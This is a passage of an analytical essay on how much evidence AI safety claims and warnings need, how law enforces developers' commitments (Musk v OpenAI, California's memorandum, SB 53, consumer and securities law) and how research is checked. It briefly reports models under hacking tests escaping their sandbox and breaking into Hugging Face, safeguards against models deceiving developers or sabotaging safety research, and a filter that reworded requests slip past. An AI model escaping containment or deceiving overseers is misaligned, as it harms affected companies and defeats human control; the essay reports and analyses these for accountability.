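Both calculations describe the same decision, so they don't set a double standard in favour of pessimists, though it can look that way. If the only loss from delay is the benefit she forgoes, then C equals B, and needing to be more than 99% sure that the filter is safe is the same as holding back if there is more than a 1% chance that it is dangerous. The two thresholds differ only because the losses differ in size. If acting on a warning would remove a life-saving diagnostic tool from hospitals, C would be large too, and the warning would need much better support.

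The thresholds are probabilities, so how much new evidence a person needs to reach one depends on what they believed beforehand. Kaur considers a regulator who starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs a test result that is 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. In Kaur's example, the acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as the unsafe one. If the unsafe model's rate is 1%, the regulator needs 915 independent prompts without a harmful answer, and if it is 0.01%, the regulator needs 92,097.

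By this measure, Alder's 50 disguised requests were far too few. Even if the filter had stopped all 50, it could still have been letting through nearly 6% of such requests (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit). Fifty rewordings of a few basic requests would also provide less evidence than 50 unrelated requests.

If the regulator started at even odds, it would need no further evidence to act on a warning, since 50% is already far above 1%. A developer could fairly question those odds. If there were good reason to put the initial probability of danger at one in 1,000, the safety claim would pass the 99% threshold without any tests, and the warning would need evidence about ten times more likely to turn up if the danger were real than if it were not. Some disputes about the burden of proof are really about this starting probability, and a developer that relies on a low one should have to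 defend it.

Tests also provide less reassurance about rare harms than about common ones. Kaur gives the example of a regulator using a 520-prompt test to judge which of two models it has. If the riskier model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts, a single harmful answer nearly doubles the odds that the regulator has that model, but a clean result changes them by less than 3%. If the rate is one in 100, the riskier model should give about five harmful answers, so a clean result is strong evidence that the regulator has the safer model, and stronger evidence than a single failure would be for the riskier one. People most want reassurance about catastrophic misuse, but if it is very rare, passing an ordinary test is very weak evidence that a model is safe. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls the burden of proof "sharply asymmetric" where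 failures could be irreversible.

The formulas are not much use if nobody can put even a rough limit on L. Someone who treats human extinction as an infinite loss would have to reject every safety claim and heed every warning, however unlikely. Jeffrey noted that Pascal's wager has the same structure, in which an enormous prize outweighs a tiny chance. The calculation works better for a particular decision, such as whether to delay a release for a month, where the downside of caution is known and people can at least argue about a range for the harm.

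### Honest warnings

Someone who acts on every warning just above the 1% threshold will be wrong about 99 times in 100. The policy is still sound, because acting on the one true warning prevents as much harm as acting on the 99 false ones causes. But so many false alarms can make the people who give the warnings look foolish, and may tempt them to describe a 2% danger as likely so that others will listen.

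The official can only use the thresholds if the probabilities she gets match the evidence. If Alder leads her to be 99% sure of a claim that its evidence makes only 90% likely, she will rely on it and can expect to lose nine times what she hoped to gain. If a company inflates a danger of 0.1% to 10%, she will accept a delay that does about ten times as much harm as it can be expected to prevent. Mistakes have different consequences for other readers, such as the physician and the vet, and an exaggerated warning stops them from making their own decisions. A warning can justify action on less evidence than a reassurance, but its author should report the sample size, the method and any contrary results just as fully.

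Developers can gain from false warnings as well as from false reassurance. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) describes a cynical reading of industry leaders' warnings, in which the leaders play up the risks to present themselves as the only people who can deal with them. If regulators believed that claim, they might rely on the companies for guidance and give them more control over their own oversight. Hiscott doesn't show that any company has done this, but the possibility is a good reason to check warnings too.

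### When asking for proof is a way to delay

A critic of higher standards might say that demands for better evidence have been used to delay regulation. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the first US regulation, a warning on cigarette packets, came only in 1966. Tobacco companies campaigned to undermine such findings while their own research confirmed the harm. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign, later wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

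The companies could create doubt without fabricating anything, by paying for many studies and publishing only those that suited them. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) tested this strategy in a computer model of scientists and policymakers who learn from one another's results, and found that it can, in principle, be very effective. Requiring more rigour in each published study would therefore not have been enough, because the public also needed to know about the studies the companies kept back.

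*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that AI policy could go the same way. It cites Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who in 2024 vetoed a bill on severe risks from advanced AI and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". It also cites the investor Martin Casado, who wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. To show the parallel, the paper prints three unlabelled calls for more evidence, and a footnote identifies one as being about tobacco, one about climate change and one about AI.

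The resemblance is striking but proves little, since people who honestly think the evidence is weak use the same words as people who are stalling. The tobacco companies' own research had confirmed the harm, whereas a sceptic about AI-made weapons may have seen no good evidence. Casper and colleagues also report that a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had for-profit industry ties that it did not disclose. The article later gained a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name them. This incomplete disclosure was poor scientific conduct by the standard that applies to everyone, though it doesn't show that the article's argument was wrong.

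*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and legal sources. This is some evidence that industry doesn't simply overwhelm regulators with its own research. However, a company that wants to delay a rule only has to say that there isn't enough evidence, which a count of citations would not pick up.

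Knowing how much evidence a warning needs helps to separate reasonable demands for proof from unreasonable ones. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers work, for example by making them register models or report incidents. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

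The costs support this distinction. If banning a type of model would cost a quarter as much as the harm it might prevent, the formula gives a threshold of 20%, and opponents can reasonably ask for evidence that the danger is that likely. Making developers publish their test results costs much less, so a small chance of serious harm is enough to justify it. Disclosure doesn't prevent harm by itself, so its expected benefit is only a fraction of L, but even a very small fraction would usually cover the cost of publishing. Some process rules are expensive and need a stronger case.

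Alder can therefore fairly ask for good evidence before a government bans its model, but not for proof that its filter has caused harm before reporting the results for disguised requests. Nor can it treat the lack of proven harm as proof of safety, since its own safety claim needs 99% confidence. These different standards of evidence don't entitle Alder's critics to present a 2% danger as an established fact, or to support any precaution regardless of its drawbacks.

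### Whether the mission still matters

These formulas have no term for a developer's charter, so the official should demand as much evidence from Birch as from Alder. Once the stakes are taken into account, a developer's stated mission doesn't change how much evidence a safety claim needs.

A developer's mission might still matter because of what the developer knows. Douglas holds scientists responsible for consequences they can foresee, and a company that has publicly warned of catastrophe can hardly say afterwards that it didn't foresee one. Its warnings also commit it to a view about the size of L. If Alder tells legislators that a failure would be disastrous, it can't consistently treat the loss as small when it decides how thoroughly to test its own filter, unless it didn't mean the warning, in which case it misled the legislators.

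This reply has some force against OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both described the dangers of what they build. But many such warnings are about future systems. A company can believe that its current model is fairly harmless and that a later one might escape human control, though it would have to say which models it meant. The reply also depends on a company's warnings, which are separate from its mission. A purely commercial company can issue a warning, and a promise to benefit humanity doesn't indicate how bad a failure would be.

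Internal documents can also show what a company knows. The tobacco companies publicly denied the danger of smoking, but their internal documents later showed that they knew about it. If Birch's staff have written memos about the weakness of its filter, those memos are as much evidence of knowledge as a speech by Alder's chief executive would be. If Birch did not know about the weakness because it had never looked for one, that would be a poor excuse.

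If regulators demanded more evidence only from companies that had admitted the danger, companies would have a reason to stop admitting it. Some already have a reason not to write it down. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that warns companies about engineers who describe a possible design fault in an email, because an opposing lawyer could use the email in court. Partly for this reason, Casper and colleagues want governments to require written risk assessments. The requirement would have to cover Birch as well as Alder, since the records of the company that says least in public may matter most.

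## How the law makes public commitments binding

American law lets only certain people enforce what a company has said about itself, so a moral complaint against Alder is not enough to bring a lawsuit. What those people must prove depends on the law they use. Many of the attempts so far have been in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters.

### Gifts to a charity

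A mission is most legally binding when people have donated money for it. Gifts to a charity for a stated purpose can form a charitable trust, and whoever controls the money must then spend it on that purpose. A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous to bring a lawsuit themselves, so the state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, acts for them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the beneficiaries of OpenAI's non-profit are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general can therefore act on humanity's behalf, although only Delaware's voters elect that official.

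Donors sometimes try to enforce a trust themselves. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He argued that they had turned his gift into an $800 billion for-profit venture. To win the trust claim, he had to show that their communications with him had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI's restructuring had violated it (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had no conditions attached (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026).

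The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a trust. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, told reporters the decision was "substantive". He was partly right, because the jurors had to choose between two accounts of when the alleged breach happened and when Musk knew of it, but they answered only the questions about timing.

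Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because the ruling created "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The ruling creates no such precedent, because it was about a deadline. It also rests on a finding of fact, which makes the appeal difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings, and the judge thought substantial evidence supported this one. If Musk did win the appeal, he would still have to prove the breach.

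Even if the lawsuit against OpenAI had fully succeeded, it would have covered only what the company did with charitable assets. A trust claim could cover the company's research only if donors had made a research practice, such as open publication, a condition of their gifts.

### California's memorandum with OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more influence than Musk because they could have challenged OpenAI's plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI wanted them to let it proceed.

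Delaware's General Corporation Law imposes few obligations on an ordinary public benefit corporation. Directors satisfy their duty to balance profit against the other interests if their decision is informed and disinterested, and some person of sound judgement would approve it. They owe the public no duty based on its interest in the benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company has to report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its stockholders. If Anthropic published a misleading study, neither a reader nor someone who owned ten shares could sue under its charter.

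OpenAI made further commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (27 October 2025), and Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to its restructuring based on them. On safety and security issues, the new company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the non-profit's board can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The company must also publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress towards its mission.

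The memorandum also gives legal substance to two of OpenAI's older statements. It requires the company to publish its Charter as the description of the principles it will use to carry out the mission. It states that the non-profit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the non-profit, its mission and its public beneficiaries, in accordance with Delaware law; the Charter had referred loosely to a fiduciary duty to humanity.

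Only Bonta's office and OpenAI are parties to the agreement, so members of the public can't sue if OpenAI breaks it. The San Francisco Superior Court hears any disputes, and neither party can end the agreement alone. Bonta said he was relying solely on what OpenAI had told him, and he consented on the condition that OpenAI hadn't left out any material fact. That gives OpenAI a strong reason to be candid with him, but the condition doesn't cover what it tells anyone else.

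Some critics of the arrangement told CalMatters, for *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), that the non-profit was in control only in name and that the for-profit company could end up making the decisions. Testimony at Musk's trial provides some evidence against this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, said that it had twice formally requested delays to models and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that had opposed the restructuring, called this encouraging in its September review of the agreement. But it found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff for overseeing the company.

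The coalition also pointed out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" issue. The definition matters a great deal for scientific conduct. If the phrase covers only decisions to train and release models, it doesn't apply to how researchers report a safety test. If it also covers the contents of a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, the directors are not allowed to consider that a flattering card would help sales.

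An accident has since tested the agreement. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised Politico's reporting, said that Bonta had opened an investigation and connected it with the memorandum's security commitments. However, Bonta said he was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with general laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights.

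Alabama's attorney general has no such agreement with OpenAI but subpoenaed the company over the same incident. MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026) gives consumer-protection law as the basis. The memorandum may make Bonta's task easier, but a state can investigate a developer with which it has no agreement. Both inquiries concern how OpenAI contained its models, not how it reported its findings.

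### California's ban on false safety statements

Since January 2026, California has also restricted what developers may tell the public, whatever their missions. Subdivision (e) of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also forbids a large frontier developer to make such a statement about whether it is following its own safety framework.

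A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a large one if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the whole act, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

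The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim is not protected. Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers and allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is.

If Alder and Birch are both large frontier developers, their summaries probably break this law. Whether a filter stops requests for help with biological weapons is plainly a matter of managing catastrophic risk. Each company would have to argue that it was reasonable to write "99% of dangerous requests" when its own appendix gave 60% for disguised ones. Alder's charter would not affect either case. The legislature's findings on why it passed the act cite the scale of the risks and developers whose reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", but do not mention missions.

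The act contains much less about how to do the research. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. But the act doesn't specify sample sizes or methods, and it encourages but doesn't require developers to match the industry's best practices. Developers can redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

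The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified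 the point in the model's system card.

OpenAI's statement that it had complied would be lawful if the company sincerely and reasonably read its framework this way. But this good-faith exception covers only statements. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to comply with its framework, and the exception does not excuse a developer that breaches it through a sincere misreading. If the system card materially changed the old rule rather than explaining it, OpenAI would also have had to publish the new framework and justify the change within 30 days.

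A court would have to decide whether OpenAI's tests were good enough to make its claim reasonable, which is about as close as SB 53 comes to regulating research quality. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

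No court has had to do so. Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and seven months later Not For Private Gain still described the violation only as something "some have claimed". Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little and lets companies choose their own safety plan and change it.

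OpenAI used that freedom in May 2026, when it published a separate, narrower framework for complying with SB 53 and European rules while keeping the older one. The older framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, but under the new one it "may solicit and obtain input", as Not For Private Gain noticed. If OpenAI breaks only the older promise, it may now face no penalty for breaking its framework. It could still be liable for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, because that part of the ban does not depend on what any framework contains.

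The act's reporting duty is also narrow. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the act did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face break-in, mainly because nobody was hurt. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the head of an AI software company said the proposal might be needed but could also burden smaller rivals.

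### Factual claims and puffery

Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, but not against puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed*, a 1997 case about grass seed, an appeals court treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery but "50% Less Mowing" as a factual claim, because someone could measure it and find it false.

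By this test, a promise to benefit all of humanity is probably puffery, and Alder's 99% is not. Florida relied on both kinds of statement when it sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) includes OpenAI's mission, and its description of safety as "core to our mission", among the marketing that allegedly misled the public. Those statements alone would be a weak basis for a lawsuit, but the state also cites checkable ones, such as OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks. That claim is a research finding, and it becomes subject to consumer law when a company uses it to attract customers.

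Customers can also sue over a company's narrower claims. In *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), a proposed class action, a subscriber alleges that Anthropic did not deliver the amount of usage it had advertised for its paid plans, a complaint that could also be made against a company with no mission.

An advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and this rule applies to the quality of the research behind the claim. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing, because the company had built it on academic writing. Alder made a similar mistake when it presented its results on easy requests as if they held for all requests.

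Competitors can also sue each other for false advertising. Under *Southland Sod*, a company can defeat a rival's advertising claim that "tests prove" something by showing that the tests were too unreliable to establish it. Birch could therefore ask a court to examine Alder's testing methods, but this would be unwise because Birch's own appendix contains the same figures.

Investors have to prove more. In an ordinary securities fraud case, they must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. Buyers don't have to prove intent if the false statement was in the registration statement for a share sale, such as Anthropic's.

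The puffery rule also applies here. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), an appeals court dismissed investors' claims over a health insurer's statements about its integrity and its commitment to following the rules, because the statements were too generic to rely on. But context can change the result. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, a federal judge let investors in the coal company Massey Energy sue over its statements about safety, which included published accident rates.

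Developers often phrase safety claims as beliefs, which gives them only limited protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Similarly, "we believe our model is safe" could mislead investors if the company had hardly tested the model. But a modest flaw in a study will rarely affect a company's share price, and investors have no case if it doesn't.

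### Warnings as evidence

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that break another law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they named five such practices, including the development of AI that improves itself. A day after the filing, when the report appeared, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

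Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that these groups allege they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may meet this requirement. Persuading a judge that building advanced AI is already unlawful looks much harder.

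The plaintiffs quote company leaders' warnings that AI could destroy humanity. They can use these warnings as evidence that the companies foresaw the danger, even if the warnings aren't promises. But a warning that a product could be dangerous doesn't make the product illegal. Google and Meta face the same claim as the two public benefit corporations, so the case doesn't depend on a company's mission. It also isn't a complaint about poor research, because the plaintiffs think the warnings are correct. Executives may, however, respond to the case by saying less in public.

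### The tobacco companies' pledge

American courts have already considered an industry's promise to put the public first. On 4 January 1954 the main tobacco companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration" in their business. They also promised to help pay for research into smoking and health, led by a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity". The advertisement is a close precedent for the AI developers' missions because it combined a promise to serve the public with a promise about science.

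Forty years later, plaintiffs argued that the companies had thereby assumed a special duty to protect public health. They relied on an old common-law rule that someone who undertakes to protect other people must do it with reasonable care, at least if those people rely on the help or the carelessness puts them at greater risk. The same rule applies to a bystander who takes charge at an accident.

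The argument had little success. Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota used it in a lawsuit in 1994. Two years later the state's supreme court ruled that Blue Cross could not bring the assumed-duty claim, because the injury was to smokers and affected the insurer only indirectly. But the court let Blue Cross pursue its claims under consumer-protection law. Federal appeals courts dismissed lawsuits by union health funds for similar reasons. These decisions depended on who was suing, so they left open whether the pledge had created a duty to smokers.

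The Frank Statement did the tobacco companies more harm as a deception than as a pledge. The US government sued them in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had defrauded the public for decades. She treated the Frank Statement as an early part of the scheme, because the companies had promised independent research and then used their research body to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009, and the companies eventually had to publish corrections. The government had to prove that the companies had said one thing while knowing another, which it did largely from their internal documents. It did not have to prove that the pledge had created a duty.

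A mission statement like "We exist to benefit humanity" is too vague for a court to enforce as a promise, but it could become part of a fraud case if internal documents showed that the AI developer was using it to sell findings it knew to be false.

### How much of this reaches research

Few of these duties depend on a mission. The duties of a charitable trust do, as do OpenAI's commitments to the two attorneys general and the mild balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. Birch would have none of these three. Duties under advertising and securities law depend on a company making a specific statement, which it can do with or without a charter. SB 53 binds every large frontier developer because of its revenue and the size of its models, although what the compliance rule requires depends partly on what each company chooses to put in its framework.

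None of these laws would have given Marcus a case over the robot hand in 2019, even if the paper's title had misled every reader. OpenAI was not selling the hand and had no publicly traded shares, and overstating the hand's success rate did not risk a catastrophe.

Judges are also reluctant to settle scientific disputes. In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), the maker of a drug for premature babies sued over a journal article that favoured a competitor's drug, alleging that the article omitted important data. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, reasoning that when authors draw conclusions about an unsettled question from data that are not fraudulent, and describe their data and methods accurately, other scientists should judge the conclusions. This is sensible, since researchers would publish less if they feared a lawsuit over every disputed inference. But it means that a developer whose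 research is weak but not fraudulent will usually be accountable only to other researchers, unless it uses the result to sell something or makes a claim about catastrophic risk.

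## How universities, drug companies and newsrooms are checked

Courts mostly leave weak but honest research for other researchers to sort out, and universities have been doing this the longest. Suppose a university team had tested a filter like Alder's and written the same summary, which reported the 99% result for dangerous requests but left the 60% result for disguised ones to an appendix. A few people would have had a chance to object before the public read it.

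### Universities

American universities need an ethics board's permission before they do federally funded research on people. Congress set up this system in 1974, two years after reporters revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease. The boards protect the people in a study, and a test of an AI filter usually has none, so no board would review it. Under federal rules, boards also should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, and a misleading safety claim does its harm through those effects.

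Private companies can do most research on people without review by an ethics board. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether other people's emotional posts affected what the users wrote. Cornell University, which employed one of the authors, decided that its board did not have to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. The journal later published an expression of concern about whether users had properly consented.

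The team would next send its paper to a journal or conference, where a few other researchers would review it, usually without pay. They would see both the summary and the appendix, so a careful reviewer could insist that the 60% figure go at the front. But reviewers seldom run an author's code, and they miss many errors even in the text. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues added nine major errors to each paper they sent to reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found about three of the nine on average.

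Whether a paper passes peer review also depends partly on luck. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, gave about a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees. They disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Some reviewers also break conference rules. ICML, another of the largest conferences in the field, caught 506 reviewers who had used AI language models after agreeing not to, according to its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). They had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total.

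### Rerunning the papers

AI agents can now test published results on a scale that volunteers never could. In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, reported on all 168 papers that ICML had picked for oral presentation that year, the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the test. SAI's system read each paper, downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments, and compared the output with the paper claim by claim. It completed 105 full runs. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them, and more than 80% in only 8.

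A claim could fail because the code crashed, software it depended on had broken, files or instructions were missing, or the output differed from the published number. SAI's own limits also lowered the scores. The median paper scored 28–30%, rising to 42–50% once SAI left out experiments that it hadn't run, had stopped early or couldn't fit on its hardware. The test therefore doesn't show that most of the claims were false. But readers can't confirm a claim if a necessary file is missing, even in papers that were supposed to be the best of the year.

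The reports disagree about how many papers these figures are drawn from. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts the 34 and the 8 among 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, not among 105. Either way, fewer than one in ten papers are above 80%. 程 also stresses that a failure to reproduce a result is not evidence of fraud. SAI reviews research as a business, so it gains if people conclude that human reviewers miss too much.

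Some of the failures are hard to blame on a missing file. The main advantage one paper claimed for its method was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but the released version had trained 6.31%. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a "judge" model that appeared nowhere in its code. Four papers relied on models that had since gone offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

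The cost explains why reviewers don't do this themselves. SAI estimated that rerunning the median paper in full would cost about $8,900 at Google's public cloud prices. Seventeen papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. 机器之心 also points out that papers without public code escape this scrutiny, which gives authors a reason not to release their code.

Two other tests support the same conclusion. In a 19-day event that ended in August 2026, 1,221 people used AI agents to examine 2,226 papers accepted by ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, refuted or disputed at least one in 23%, and fully reproduced 266 papers (12%). The organiser, Hugging Face (2026), gave two points for fully reproducing a claim, two for fully refuting it and one for reproducing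 it on a small scale. Participants therefore had no reason to favour one verdict, but they did have reason to choose papers that took few resources to test. Separate teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, so one failed rerun by an AI agent should not count as a refutation.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues drew 100 papers at random to avoid choosing easy ones. Their agent compared each paper with its code. Eighty-seven papers had publicly released code, but only 8 had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies the agent reported and judged 1.7% of them wrong, and 10% either wrong or trivial.

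Psychology has had similar trouble. In 2015 psychologists repeated 100 published studies, and 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. They collected new data, and a true finding can fail to recur in a different group of people. It should be much easier to get the same result by rerunning the same code on the same data.

Critics of a published machine learning paper have few formal ways to get it corrected. *Position* (2025), which calls on conferences to create a track for refutations, lists several celebrated papers that reputable researchers publicly contested, including a privacy paper that won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces an official track for studies that test published claims, though authors must first get their work into a particular journal.

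### Misconduct and hidden interests

A colleague who thought the university team had faked its results could complain to the university. The main US misconduct rule, 42 CFR 93, covers research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) revised the rule, and universities have had to apply the new version since January 2026. Other federal agencies have similar rules.

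Misconduct is hard to prove under the rule. The researcher must have fabricated, falsified or plagiarised, and in doing so departed significantly from what other researchers in the field accept. The researcher must also have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* notes that the revised rule defines these terms, which the old one did not. Recklessness now means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

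A university investigates its own researchers, although a finding of misconduct could embarrass it and lose it grants. The Office of Research Integrity, a federal agency, reviews the investigation and can bar a guilty researcher from federal funding. Under the revised rule, the university decides whether an error was honest and whether to tell journals about a finding, according to Thompson Grants' *Sneak Preview*. Hinckley Allen's *ORI Issues Final Revisions to 2005 PHS Research Misconduct Regulations* reports that the government dropped a proposal to publish notices of some cases that ended without a finding. Outsiders may therefore never hear about those cases.

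The office usually announces only about ten findings a year, but misconduct is probably much more common. Daniele Fanelli pooled anonymous surveys in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009) and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, and up to a third admitted to other dubious practices.

Journals can also retract a paper, whether or not anyone has found misconduct. K-Dense's *Reproduction Not Generation AI for Science* reports, citing *Nature*, that journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record. Most came from one publisher, Hindawi, which was removing papers that had passed sham peer review. Even in that year, journals retracted only about one paper for every 500 they published.

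Readers may also not know who paid the researchers. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The team searched public records for authors who had worked for, taken money from or collaborated with employees of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period that each journal's disclosure policy covers. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could learn of a tie from only 20% of the papers. Of the 227 papers whose authors had declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

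Editors with recent industry ties handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of those papers disclosed the ties. About 30% of the reviewers who agreed to be named also had recent industry ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that at most one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers.

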